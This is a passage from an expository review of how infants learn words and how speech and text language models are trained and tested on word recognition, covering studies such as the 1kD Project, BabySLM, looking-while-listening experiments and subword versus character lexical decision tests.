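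Words were harder for the model to learn. Lavechin and colleagues played it pairs such as "camp" and "pamp" and checked whether it gave the real word a higher probability. After training on 3,200 hours of speech, it did so almost 63% of the time. A model that always got about a quarter of the pairs right and guessed on the rest would score about the same. The model did better on words that were frequent in its training data.

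Audiobooks are also much easier to learn from than the speech infants hear, which is typically only 0 to 10 decibels louder than the background. In a 2024 study, Lavechin and colleagues trained the same kind of model on audio from recorders that children wore at home. Unlike the model trained on audiobooks, it showed no advantage in the language it was trained on. It regained part of that advantage after they helped it separate speech from other noise and tell speakers apart, and added artificial variation to the recordings. The experiment tested speech sounds rather than words, but a model that has not learned the sounds of its language has a poor basis for learning words.

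Other researchers have tried to make the word tests more relevant to children. In 2023, Lavechin and colleagues introduced BabySLM, which takes its real words from transcripts of conversations with children, though its stimuli are disputed. The same year, Khorrami and colleagues introduced the CDI-Lextest, which uses 89 words from the short English versions of the CDI. A synthesizer produces each word in several voices and intonations, and the score depends on how closely the model's representations of the same word cluster. A model does well if its representation of "dog" in one voice is closer to "dog" in another voice than to "doll". The test measures only the recognition of word forms.

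### Recording the first 1,000 days

Most of these models represent an average child. Researchers need far more recordings of each child to model individual children, so Uri Hasson's laboratory at Princeton University collected a dataset that Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) describe in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*. Between February 2022 and May 2025, cameras and microphones recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, producing about 1.18 million hours of raw audio and video. Caregivers completed CDI checklists every month, starting when the infants were eight months old.

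Recording on this scale raises privacy problems. The researchers waited two weeks before processing anything so that families could ask for deletions. They received 101 requests and deleted 297 hours. The children can have their own recordings deleted when they turn 18.

The modeling study, *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), covers eight of the children. It first appeared as a preprint in March 2026, and *Science* had published it by early November, when Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) described it for a Russian science magazine in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*. Her account matches the preprint on the main design and findings. The detailed figures below come from the preprint and may differ from those in *Science*.

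Software found and transcribed the speech near each of the eight children, yielding 1,900 to 6,600 hours and roughly 6 to 27 million words per child. In an important simplification, the researchers then discarded the original sound and had a speech synthesizer read the transcripts aloud in eight adult female voices. One voice, which read 30% of the material, imitated the child's mother.

### The learning agent

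Raviv and colleagues trained a separate model, which they call a learning agent, on each child's speech. All eight models had the same design and started with random settings. The encoder assigns each 20-millisecond slice of sound to one of 512 units. During training, the program hides 80% of the encoder's input, and the encoder learns to predict which units the hidden parts belong to. The predictor, which the researchers call the decoder, merges repeated units and learns to predict the next one.

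The agents received the speech in the order it was recorded, one simulated day at a time, whereas engineers usually shuffle training data and go through it several times. Training began at a simulated age of two months with two hours of speech a day, and the daily amount rose to eight hours by 14 months. This schedule was the same for every child, so a simulated day might not contain the same speech as the real day. Three children's recordings had too little usable speech to fill the schedule beyond 14 to 20 months, so the researchers extrapolated those agents' later progress.

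After each day's speech, the program trained the agent on a replay of speech sampled from earlier days, favoring recent ones. The sample was as long as that day's speech, and the agent went through it at least 24 times. With eight hours of speech a day, that is at least 192 hours of replay every simulated night. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the way sleep consolidates memories. Children do seem to consolidate new words during sleep, but the amount of repetition is hard to reconcile with human learning. Räsänen lists the need for many passes over the same data among the implausible features of current speech models.

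### When a sound sequence counts as a learned word

The agent's "dictionary" is a record that the researchers build by testing it. At the end of each simulated week, they run the agent on the following week's speech, before training on it, and look at the probabilities the decoder gives to the units that actually occur. They smooth these probabilities over time so that one bad guess matters less. They then divide the string of units into segments, starting a new segment whenever one of these things happens:

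1. The transcript shows that a new word begins.
2. The smoothed probability falls below 0.05.
3. The smoothed probability drops more than 0.3 below its highest value in the segment and is also below 0.6.

An occurrence of a word counts as correctly predicted if a segment covers at least 90% of its duration. The word counts as learned once the agent has predicted 15 occurrences correctly. "Eat", "eating" and "ate" count as one word.

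If the smoothed probabilities during "ball" are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, no new segment begins inside the word, so this occurrence counts. If they are instead 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, a new segment begins at the third unit, because 0.3 is 0.5 below the maximum. Neither segment then covers 90% of "ball", so the occurrence doesn't count.

This rule is lenient. A word whose units all have a probability of 0.1 would pass, because 0.1 is above the minimum and there is no drop. That is far better than the 0.002 expected from random guessing among 512 units, but few people would call it a confident prediction. Raviv and colleagues varied the thresholds and found that the agent's progress still followed the child's closely.

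A more serious problem is that the scoring program uses the transcript to locate the start of each word. The agent did not receive this information in training, but the test can't show that it can segment speech into words by itself, as infants must. The test also doesn't measure whether the agent prefers real words to invented ones, so the agent's vocabulary counts can't be compared with STELA's 63%.

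### Phonemes and vocabulary

The researchers report one child, whom they call Coral, in most detail. After 24 months of training, Coral's agent had units that corresponded to 38 of the 39 English phonemes they tested, all but the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare. On average, the best unit for each of the 38 phonemes matched that phoneme 91% of the time. Several units usually shared a phoneme, so the agent's categories were finer than a linguist's. The eight agents each learned between 36 and 38 phonemes, mostly by 12 to 15 months. A phoneme counted as learned when selective units covered at least 30% of its occurrences, so an agent could meet this threshold and still make many errors.

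Raviv and colleagues measured vocabulary with 649 single words from the CDI checklist. Coral's caregivers reported that she understood 97 of them at 12 months. Comprehension reports ended at 16 months, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the earlier reports and extended it to estimate that she understood 632 words at 24 months. The agent also learned nearly all of the 649 words, at a similar pace. It learned thousands of words that were not on the checklist as well.

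The other agents matched their children about as well. Each child and its agent reached 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the vocabulary an average of 22 days apart. The children reached half the checklist at ages from about 12 to 22 months, and their agents reproduced these differences. The agents matched the steepness of the curves less well, because they tended to start later than the children and then learn faster.

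### Less speech and less replay

To find out how much speech the agent needed, the researchers trained Coral's agent again on part of each day's speech. The results at 24 months were as follows:

| Share of the daily speech | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% (just under 1 hour) | None of the 649 checklist words |
| 30% (about 2.6 hours) | 80 checklist words |
| 50% (up to 4 hours) | 19% of the total vocabulary learned from all the speech |
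| 70% | About 90% of the checklist words learned from all the speech |

Replay mattered just as much. The agent struggled to learn words with one to five passes a day in total. It needed about 25 to 30, and further passes added little. Raviv and colleagues conclude that children's everyday surroundings contain enough structure for learning words, but that a learner must also revisit its experience.

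The experiments don't fully support this conclusion, because removing speech or replay also removes training. The number of times the program adjusts an agent's settings is

updates = hours of speech × passes per day × updates per hour

An agent that hears everything once gets one twenty-fifth as many updates as an agent that makes 25 passes. It might fail because it has had too little practice of any kind, rather than because it lacks memories of earlier days. The researchers also found that the agent learned faster with more frequent updates. A fairer test would keep the number of updates the same and change only what the agent practices on.

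The decoder's schedule may also exaggerate the effect of less speech. The program holds back the decoder's learning for a set number of updates so that the encoder can settle first. For Coral, this delay ends at an age of about 16 months, when an agent with all the speech has heard roughly half of its 24-month total. Unless the researchers changed the schedule for the smaller amounts, an agent with 10% or 30% of the speech would never have reached the end of the delay.

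### How much of the match comes from the settings

The close match between agents and children is less surprising because the researchers adjusted three of the settings for each child, using that child's own vocabulary curve.

They set the number of updates per hour so that the agent would complete about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words. With 25 passes a day, the agent would make 5 updates per hour for a child who reached 50 words after 800 hours of speech, and 2.5 for a child who needed 1,600 hours. They set the decoder to start learning in earnest at the age when the child knew half the checklist. They tried 25, 30, 35 and 40 passes a day and kept the number that best matched the child's progress.

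An agent modelling a fast learner was therefore set up to learn fast, so the match between when the agent and the child knew half the words is weak evidence about why children differ. Raviv and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the three settings as differences in the children's own learning abilities, but they can't separate those abilities from the effects of the home. Training all eight agents with identical settings would show how much of the variation comes from the speech alone. The study does show that a single design can learn from eight different households with only these three settings adjusted.

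The synthetic speech is another major limitation. Transcription software had already identified the words, and the synthesizer pronounced them clearly, without background noise or overlapping speech. It gave fathers and siblings women's voices and removed the original speakers' natural rhythm and stress, which help infants find words. The agents still had to discover units in continuous sound, but they avoided most of the difficulties that defeated the earlier models trained on home recordings. Raviv and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and reserve the first two simulated months for a future agent that would learn to separate speech from noise.

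The comparison is also between two kinds of knowledge. Coral's caregivers reported the words she understood, while her agent counted as knowing "ball" when it could predict the sound. The agent never encountered a ball, a picture of one or a person who wanted one, so at most it had learned the word form. The similar curves may mean that children first understand words at about the time the sounds of those words become predictable, but the study doesn't test this.

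### What pictures add

Several research groups have trained speech models on images as well as speech. A visually grounded speech model is a contrastive vision-language model that learns from photographs paired with spoken descriptions instead of written ones. It has one network for sound and another for images.

Pictures can help a model find words as well as learn their meanings. If a learner hears "look at the ball" and "throw me the ball" while a ball is in view, the stretch of sound that best predicts the ball is "ball". Okko Räsänen and Heikki Rasilo proposed in 2015 that a learner could find words this way without a separate mechanism for segmentation. Khorrami and Räsänen tested the idea in 2021 with several network designs, using both synthetic and natural speech. Phoneme information was clearest in the networks' early layers and word information in the deeper ones. The networks'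 activity also indicated word boundaries at well above chance, without the networks being trained to find them. The results held for recordings of speech to infants that were not in the training data.

In 2023, Khorrami and colleagues compared different mixtures of speech and pictures for training a model. When trained on speech alone, the model could distinguish words from nonwords to some extent but did not learn what words referred to. When pictures were added after a period of speech alone, it learned to distinguish words much faster and began to link them to objects. It always learned phonemes first, then word forms, then referents, even when the training emphasized pictures from the start. A child could therefore learn sounds before words without trying to learn sounds.

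These models have had an unrealistic amount of help. Some learned from hundreds of thousands of photographs with descriptions, while parents often talk about things the infant can't see. In 2025, Khorrami and Räsänen trained a model that heard the names of 80 common objects while seeing them only about as often as infants are estimated to in daily life. With two to six months of such experience, the model learned to tell the words apart and match them to objects, but only if it had first spent a simulated six months listening to speech without pictures. A learner that rarely hears objects named while seeing them apparently needs to know the sounds of the language fairly well before it can learn from those occasions.

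That study used still photographs with spoken captions, and such photographs suit some words better than others. Havard and colleagues found in 2019 that an English model relied mainly on nouns. In 2023, Merkx and colleagues found that another model learned nouns but not verbs, probably because a single image rarely shows an action clearly. Räsänen and Khorrami used real speech from infants' head-mounted cameras in 2019 and saw the first signs of word learning after about 3.5 hours, but they replaced the images with handwritten labels for what the infant was attending to. As of March 2026, Räsänen knew of no study that had trained a model on both the real sounds and sights of infants' lives at a realistic scale.

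## Recognizing words: looking tests and lexical decision

Infants understand some words months before they can say any, so researchers test their recognition by watching where they look. The standard method is looking-while-listening. According to *Improving the robustness of infant lexical processing speed measures*, it grew out of the finding that adults tend to look at an object when someone names it. Anne Fernald and her colleagues turned this into a test for young children in the 1990s.

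When a child who sees a ball and a shoe hears "Look at the ball!", researchers calculate her accuracy from her gaze:

accuracy = time on the ball / (time on the ball + time on the shoe)

Researchers start measuring looking time about a fifth of a second after the word begins, because eye movements take time to plan, and stop after two to four seconds. If the word is "ball", a child who looks at the ball for 1.8 seconds and at the shoe for 1.2 seconds has an accuracy of 0.6. A child who doesn't know the word should average about 0.5.

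Researchers also measure reaction time, which is how long the child takes to move her eyes to the ball after the word begins. They can use only the trials in which she is looking at the shoe when the word begins, since a child already looking at the ball has no reason to move her eyes.

### Word knowledge at six to nine months

*At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2012) reports a looking test of 33 infants. The results challenged the view, then held by most researchers, that infants spend their first months learning the sounds of their language and begin to learn meanings between 9 and 15 months, once they can grasp other people's intentions.

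Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen. The parent heard a sentence over headphones and repeated it aloud, so the infant heard the word in a familiar voice. In 32 trials, the screen showed one food and one body part, such as a banana and some hair. The other 16 trials showed a single scene, such as a table with several foods on it.

Infants find some pictures more interesting than others, whatever anyone says. Bergelson and Swingley corrected for this by comparing looks to the same picture under two different words:

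score = share of looking at the banana after "banana" − share of looking at the banana after "hair"

Suppose an infant prefers the picture of hair and spends only 40% of her looking time on the picture of a banana when she hears "banana". If that share falls to 33% when she hears "hair", her score is the difference, 0.07, which is still positive.

Of the 33 infants, 26 had a positive average score. The overall average was 0.074, meaning that infants spent about seven percentage points more of their looking time on a picture when they heard its name than when they heard the other picture's name. The effect was statistically significant even among the six- and seven-month-olds, who averaged 0.058. In the scenes, infants had to tell the banana from other foods. They looked at an item 4.2 percentage points more after hearing its name than before. That result was significant when averaged by infant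 but fell just short of significance when averaged by word.

The infants had no training in the laboratory, so they must have learned the words at home, although their parents most often reported on the CDI that their child understood no words.

The experiment could not show how many words an infant knew, or which ones. An infant who knows "banana" but not "hair" can get a positive score for the pair, because it is enough for "banana" to change where she looks. Bergelson and Swingley make a similar point and say that confirming knowledge of a particular word would take many more trials on fewer words.

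Later evidence mostly supports this finding. *Early word comprehension in infants* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2015) replicated it with new words and video clips in 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports a similar test of infants whom adults rarely speak to. Hearing a picture's name raised the odds of looking at that picture, rather than the other one, by 28%. But *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants* reports that infants succeeded only when they had additional cues from word frequency, so the earliest knowledge may be fragile or hard to detect.

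Bergelson and Swingley also tested older children in 2012. Performance hardly changed between 6 and 13 months, then improved sharply at around 14 months. The 2015 study found the same jump. The older children may have known the words better. They may also have understood the sentences around the words, or realized that the experiment was a game of finding things. A looking test measures some of these other skills along with word knowledge.

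### Faster and more accurate with age

One laboratory can usually test only a few dozen children within a narrow range of ages. Frank and colleagues therefore combined 26 datasets from Peekbank, an open database of looking experiments. Their sample contained 2,555 children aged six months to five years who were learning only English. The children took part in 4,124 sessions, with an average of 15 usable trials per session for accuracy but only five or six for reaction time.

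Accuracy and speed both improved throughout this age range, and the children also became more consistent from trial to trial. The improvement was roughly steady when Frank and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of age, which means that children gained about as much between their first and second birthdays as between their second and fourth. For reaction time, the relationship was

log(reaction time) = *a* − *b* × log(age)

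where *a* and *b* are constants. Psychologists call this pattern the power law of practice and find it in many skills, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. Frank and colleagues take it as evidence that recognizing words is itself a skill that children practice. They compared only smooth curves, so their analysis doesn't settle whether there is a real jump at 14 months.

Fourteen of the datasets included CDI checklists. Among children of the same age, those with larger vocabularies tended to recognize words more accurately (a correlation of 0.45) and more quickly (a correlation of −0.35 with reaction time). Children who were faster in their first session also had faster vocabulary growth afterward.

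Fast recognition could help a child learn new words. If she recognizes "ball" at once in "Can you put the ball in the crate?", she has more time to work out what "crate" means. But a large vocabulary could also make recognition faster, or general cognitive ability could improve both. Frank and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They found no sign that the children whose speed improved most also gained words fastest, as would be expected if recognition and vocabulary drove each other's growth. However, only five of the datasets followed children over time, so the lack of an effect is hard to interpret. Most of the children also came from educated families living near universities.

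### Lexical decision in adults

Psychologists can ask adults directly whether something is a word. In lexical decision, a string of letters such as "sending" or "monding" appears on a screen, and the person presses one button if it is a word and another if it isn't. The experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long it took. The British Lexicon Project, which Lopardo and colleagues used in their study of tokenizers, has response times and accuracy for 28,730 English words. People generally respond faster and more accurately to common words, so researchers use response times as a measure of how easily people retrieve a word from memory. In another version of the test, a person sees a word and a non-word together and chooses the word.

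In either version, someone who has seen "gestalt" in print a few times can correctly accept it as a word without being able to define it. Meaning still affects the answers, though. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) describes experiments in which people saw a real word and then an invented one. They were slower and less accurate at rejecting the invented word when its letter sequences suggested a meaning related to the real word's.

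By contrast, an infant who has heard "ball" hundreds of times but has never connected it with anything would fail the looking test, even though she would recognize the sound. Infants can recognize some word forms as early as 4.5 months, when they can tell their own name from names with a similar rhythm. *Early Word Recognition and Later Language Skills* relates recognizing a word's form to connecting it with what it names. Researchers measured infants' brain responses to familiar word forms at 10 months and gave them a looking test at 16 months. In that test, only the infants whose brain responses had been more mature at 10 months looked at the named pictures more than chance would predict.

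A language model that passes a lexical decision test has matched an infant who recognizes a familiar sound, but it has not linked a word to an object, as Bergelson and Swingley's infants did when they heard "banana" and looked at the banana.

### Words and non-words in language models

Bunzeck and Zarrieß adapted the two-choice version of lexical decision for language models. They took 1,000 common English words, which occurred more than seven times per million words in standard collections of English, and 1,000 rare ones, which occurred fewer than 0.7 times. The program Wuggy then made a non-word from each, such as "monding" from "sending". The non-words had the same length as the originals and similar syllable patterns, so they looked like plausible English.

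Making sure that a string isn't a word is harder than it seems. Bunzeck and Zarrieß illustrate their test with "doggie" as the word and "moggie" as the nonword, but "moggie" is an informal British word for a cat.

A model can't press a button, so the researchers compared surprisals. An answer counts as correct if

surprisal(word | context) < surprisal(non-word | context)

With a word and a non-word in every pair, guessing would be right half the time. The test had three conditions:

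- **No context.** The only thing before the word or non-word is a space.
- **Fitting context.** The researchers took a sentence from film and television subtitles that contained the word, and made a second version with the non-word in its place. An example of such a pair would be "She is sending a letter" and "She is monding a letter".
- **Unrelated context.** The researchers put the word and the non-word in the same position in a sentence where neither belongs, such as "He ate the sending" and "He ate the monding".

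Bunzeck and Zarrieß call these conditions "lexical decision", "surprisal" and "anti-surprisal", although all three compare surprisals. Their title's claim that surprisal hides the weakness of subword models refers to the condition with the fitting context.

They trained six small Llama-type models on 10 million words from the BabyLM collection. Three used BPE with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, and three used single characters with a vocabulary of 102 symbols. They also tested models that other researchers had trained: several Pythia subword models, which learned from 825 gigabytes of text, and two GPT-2 models trained on 100 million words. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of pairs each model got right.

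| Model | Frequent words, no context | Frequent words, fitting context | Frequent words, unrelated context | Rare words, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword Llama, 2.5 million parameters | 70.9 | 86.7 | 78.6 | 58.4 |
| Subword Llama, 30 million | 83.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 68.6 |
| Subword Pythia, 1 billion | 87.5 | 97.7 | 76.6 | 83.2 |
| Character Llama, 0.5 million | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 83.0 |
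| Character Llama, 22 million | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 93.3 |
| Character GPT-2, 85 million | 98.7 | 99.8 | 98.0 | 97.3 |

Without context, every character model scored between 97% and 99% on frequent words. The best subword model, a Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, reached 87.8%. Putting the words in a fitting sentence almost closed this gap for the larger subword models, but putting them in an unrelated sentence did not. The billion-parameter Pythia did worse on frequent words in an unrelated sentence than with no sentence. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that such a model strongly predicts particular common words at each point in a sentence, so it gives an especially low probability to a common word in the wrong place.

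They conclude that subword models are poor at recognizing words outside plausible contexts. If so, a model with half a million parameters, trained on 10 million words, recognizes common English words better than a model about 3,000 times larger trained on a large part of the internet. That would be surprising, so the scoring deserves a close look.

### Learning curves for words and syntax

Bunzeck and Zarrieß also tested their six Llama models at 19 points in training, 10 of which fell in the first tenth, and the Pythia models at similar intervals. They compared the scores on words with scores on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. One pair might contrast "these dogs" with "this dogs".

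In the character models, accuracy on frequent words rose almost immediately and then leveled off. Accuracy on rare words rose a little later, and accuracy on most kinds of grammatical knowledge rose later still. In the subword models, accuracy on words and syntax rose together. Across the saved copies of the largest subword Llama, accuracy on frequent words and accuracy on agreement between nouns and words like "these" had a rank correlation of 0.99. For the largest character Llama, the correlation was 0.52.

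The correlations are less informative than they look. Any two abilities that keep improving throughout training will be strongly correlated. The character models were close to 100% on frequent words early in training, so small fluctuations determined how the copies ranked after that, which alone would weaken the correlation. The character models also learned less syntax. The smallest finished with 52.7% on BLiMP, barely above chance, compared with 59.8% for the smallest subword Llama. Word knowledge came first in the smallest character model partly because it never learned most of the grammar.

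Bunzeck and Zarrieß consider the character models more like children, who recognize single words before they understand grammar. The results from six-month-olds support the view that children start recognizing words early. But Frank and colleagues observe that vocabulary and grammar grow rapidly and together in the second year, so a model in which both improve at the same time isn't obviously unlike a toddler. Other studies that Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite find that the two abilities are related but separable in children.

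### How averaging over tokens changes the answer

A subword tokenizer often keeps a common word whole but splits a non-word into pieces. Bunzeck and Zarrieß average surprisal over a string's tokens, so this split can reverse the result of comparing the word with the non-word.

Suppose a model treats "sending" as one token with a surprisal of 12 bits, but splits "monding" into "mond" (15 bits) and "ing" (3 bits, because it is a common ending).

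| | Tokens | Total surprisal | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| sending | 1 | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| monding | 2 | 18 bits | 9 bits |

Based on the totals, the model gives "sending" 64 times the probability of "monding". But "monding" has the lower average surprisal per token, so the test counts this as an error. Easily predicted endings lower the average for non-words, while a word that is a single token has no separate ending to lower its average.

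Character models don't have this problem because each word has the same number of characters as its non-word, so dividing by the number of tokens can't change which has the lower surprisal. Averaging can therefore lower the scores of subword models without affecting those of character models.

Two details in the results suggest that it did. The subword GPT-2 chose the right string for only 35.6% of frequent words, but for 79.1% of rare ones. A model with no knowledge of words should score about 50%, so something was systematically favoring the non-words among the frequent items. Frequent words are the most likely to be single tokens, and averaging distorts the comparison most for single-token words. The subword Llamas also gave non-words lower average surprisals at the start of training, and began to favor real words only after the first tenth of training. If averaging lowered their early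 scores, it would also make their word learning look later than it was, and so affect the comparison with syntax.

Averaging can't fully explain these results. Averaging alone would make subword models do better on rare words than on frequent ones, but the subword Llama and Pythia models did better on frequent words. Some of the gap between subword and character models may well be real.

Using total surprisal instead would create a different problem, because an untrained model could pass the test. If it gave 8,000 tokens equal probability, each token would have a surprisal of about 13 bits, so a single-token word would total 13 bits and a two-token non-word 26. The difference would come from the tokenizer, which made common words into single tokens. A fair comparison would report both averages and totals, and include untrained models. Bunzeck and Zarrieß reported only averages.

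A subword model may also contain information about words that neither rule detects. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the internal activity of such models differs between words and non-words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced how one model assembles the pieces of a word in its early layers.

### Familiar sound patterns

A person who has never seen "blick" or "bnick" can still tell that "blick" is more like English. A model could likewise choose many real words correctly by learning which sounds or letters usually go together, without learning any particular word.

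Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, investigated this in BabySLM, the test that takes its real words from conversations with children. They scored each item by how well its sounds follow English patterns:

pattern score = Σ log *P*(sound | the two sounds before it)

They estimated these probabilities from a list of words, counting each word once however common it was. The real word had the better score in 70.3% of BabySLM's 17,706 pairs. A model that had learned only which groups of three sounds are common would therefore score about 70%.

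Bunzeck and Zarrieß report earlier BabySLM scores of 56.8% for a model trained on speech, 75.4% for a recurrent network trained on phonemes, 70% for an ordinary GPT-2 and nearly 90% for a character-based GPT-2. Three-sound patterns alone could account for the ordinary GPT-2's score and most of the phoneme network's, but not for that of the character-based GPT-2.

The cause is Wuggy, the program that generated the non-words, which BabySLM also used. It controls for pairs of neighboring sounds but not for groups of three. Real words tend to have the more common groups, partly because people gradually reshape awkward words as they learn and repeat them.

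Ku and Pierrehumbert built a new test with 4,129 pairs. In about half of them, the word and the non-word had the same number of sounds and nearly equal pattern scores, as with "pencil" and "blaver". In the other 2,000, which they call inverted pairs, the non-word scored much higher. For example, "gestalt" scored −39.9, while the invented "plation" scored −13.2. They discarded thousands of candidate non-words that sounded like real words when spoken.

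They then trained eight models, four on 10 million words and four on 100 million. At each size, one model learned from ordinary spelling and three from phonemes. For two of the phoneme models, the text also had marks for features such as phrase boundaries and rising intonation. All eight used BPE and learned to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models at each size.

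| Type of pair | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patterns, real word is one token | 93.0–99.1% | 97.9–98.8% |
| Similar patterns, real word is several tokens | 76.8–81.9% | 80.1–81.3% |
| Inverted | 47.9–50.6% | 39.6–49.6% |

The high scores for single-token words are weak evidence of word recognition, as Ku and Pierrehumbert acknowledge. They added up the scores of the tokens instead of averaging them, which makes almost any model favor a word that is a single token. The results for words of several tokens are better evidence, because accuracy was about 80% even though the non-words had equally good sound patterns. The models had therefore learned something about the particular words.

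On the inverted pairs, no model scored meaningfully above chance, and the larger phoneme models scored below it. Ku and Pierrehumbert regard this result as decisive. They conclude that this kind of score mainly reflects how familiar the sounds are, and that some of the earlier success on BabySLM came from the design of its non-words.

A model that followed the three-sound patterns exactly would choose the non-word in every inverted pair and score 0%. A score of 40% to 50% suggests that familiarity with the real word outweighed the non-word's much better sound pattern in many of the pairs, so the result doesn't mean that the models lacked word knowledge. The score reflects both influences, and the researcher's choice of non-words determines which dominates.

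Part of the disagreement is about what the test should measure. Ku and Pierrehumbert define a word as a form together with a meaning, and think a lexical decision test should show whether the form has a meaning. Bunzeck and Zarrieß ask only whether the model knows that the string exists in English. A character model that has learned the exact sequence of letters in "sending" could pass their test without having learned anything about what the word means.

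Their non-words also came from Wuggy, so familiar letter patterns probably raised their scores too. Short patterns are unlikely to account for scores of 97% to 99% on frequent words, but nobody measured how well such patterns alone would score on these pairs. Ku and Pierrehumbert leave character models to future work. Inverted pairs would be a useful way to test whether the character models keep their advantage.

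### Asking a large model directly

Researchers can ask a chatbot whether a word exists instead of comparing probabilities. Jung and Gonen (2026) did something similar with 23 models in *PhantomBench*. They invented technical terms by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some are single words, such as "Clutterine", but many are phrases, such as "levamisole dermatitis".

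When asked whether an invented term existed, the models usually rejected it. On a set of about 1,000 such terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to do so 6.3% of the time, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.3%, and Gemma 3, a much smaller Google model, 33.3%. But when Jung and Gonen instead asked what a term meant, which implies that it exists, Gemini 3.6 Flash treated the term as real 41.6% of the time.

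These error rates aren't comparable to Bunzeck and Zarrieß's percentages. Their test pairs a real word with an invented one, and the model has to favor the real word. On a list of only invented terms, a model that called every term nonexistent would make no errors. Jung and Gonen therefore also tested common terms, and found that the models that most often declined to answer about invented terms also tended to decline more often about real ones. Rejecting a phrase such as "levamisole dermatitis" takes some knowledge of medicine as well as of English vocabulary, because "levamisole" and "dermatitis" are both real words.

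## The mental lexicon and how a language model stores words

A person who accepts "sending" and rejects "monding" must have stored something about "sending" in the mental lexicon. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, note that researchers often picture this store as a network linking words that are related in meaning, similar in sound or used together. Psychologists cannot observe it directly, so they infer its properties from how quickly people respond to words and the mistakes they make.

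### Evidence from adults

People recognize and read aloud common words faster than rare ones, so the lexicon must keep some record of how often a person has met each word. They also recognize "nurse" faster after reading "doctor" than after an unrelated word. Psychologists call this effect priming and take it as evidence that related words are connected.

Words that sound alike compete. An adult who hears "beaker" while looking at several pictures often glances at the picture of a beetle, because the two words start with the same sounds. The listener seems to consider several words at once and drop those that no longer match. The evidence from reading is less consistent. *An experimental and computational study of an Estonian single-person word naming* (Lõo, Tavast and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which people read Estonian nouns aloud faster if many other words had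 similar spellings. In British lexical decision data, similar words sped up some people, slowed down others and made no difference to the rest.

Slips of the tongue also provide evidence about how the lexicon is organized. A speaker may say "fork" instead of "spoon", which suggests that words with related meanings are close together in the lexicon, or "equivocal" instead of "equivalent", which suggests the same for words with similar sounds. The wrong word is usually the same part of speech as the intended one, so grammatical information probably helps speakers select words.

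### Separate entries or learned connections

The oldest accounts compare the lexicon to a printed dictionary, in which a reader finds the entry for a word and then looks up its pronunciation and meaning there. In 1976 Kenneth Forster proposed that people search entries in order of frequency, which would explain why they recognize common words faster. In 1981 James McClelland and David Rumelhart replaced the search with a network in which each word has its own unit, and letters activate the units of all the words that contain them. Units for common words start with higher activation, and active units suppress the units of other words.

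Other researchers think there are no separate entries, and that knowledge of a word is spread over many learned connections, each of which also serves other words. Harald Baayen and colleagues' discriminative lexicon is a simple model of this kind. It represents a word's form by the short letter sequences it contains, and its meaning by a list of numbers, usually calculated from the contexts in which the word occurs. If the table **C** holds the forms of all the words and the table **S** holds their meanings, comprehension is a table of weights **F** such that

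**S** ≈ **CF**

A second table of weights converts meanings into forms, for production.

Lõo and colleagues illustrate the tables with "cup", "cut" and "cub". Suppose that meanings have only two numbers, one for "container" and one for "animal". "Cup" is then (1, 0), "cut" is (0, 0) and "cub" is (0, 1). With # marking the edge of a word, the smallest weights that give the right meanings are:

| Letter sequence | Container | Animal |
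|---|---|---|
| #cu | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cup | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| up# | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| cut | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| ut# | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| cub | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| ub# | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The model computes the meaning of "cup" by adding the rows for "#cu", "cup" and "up#", which gives 1 for "container" and 0 for "animal". No single row is the entry for "cup", since "#cu" contributes to all three words. On its own, "#cu" weakly supports both "container" and "animal", much as the start of "beaker" also brings a beetle to mind. The invented word "zup" would not be in a dictionary, but the model gives it 0.4 for "container" because it ends like "cup".

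With thousands of words, no set of weights represents every word exactly. If common words have more influence during learning, the model represents them more accurately, and this accounts for the effect of frequency in the model.

Lõo and colleagues tested the model on one Estonian speaker, who read many words aloud while a camera tracked their eyes. Measures from the model predicted how soon the speaker began to talk, how long each spoken word lasted and how long they looked at the written word. Traditional measures such as frequency, length and number of similar words predicted the first two slightly better and the third equally well. These results don't settle the disagreement, because both kinds of account predict that frequency and similarity matter.

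### How a child's lexicon differs

A one-year-old knows few words, so she seldom needs fine detail to tell them apart. In 1997 Christine Stager and Janet Werker taught 14-month-olds to pair "bih" with one object and "dih" with another. The infants didn't notice when the researchers swapped the names, although infants can hear the difference between the two syllables. Children seem to store familiar words in more detail. Daniel Swingley and Richard Aslin reported in 2000 that children aged 18 to 23 months looked less at a picture of a baby after hearing "vaby" than after hearing "baby". The 14-month-olds may therefore have missed the swap because it is hard to learn two similar words in a few minutes.

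Links between words also take time to develop. In 2009 Natalia Arias-Trejo and Kim Plunkett found priming between related words at 21 months but not at 18. Even at school age, children asked what "dog" makes them think of often give a word that would go with it in a sentence, such as "bark", while adults more often say "cat". A child's entry for a word keeps developing after she first recognizes it. Frank and colleagues found that recognition gets faster and more accurate until at least age five.

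### Why a token list is not a lexicon

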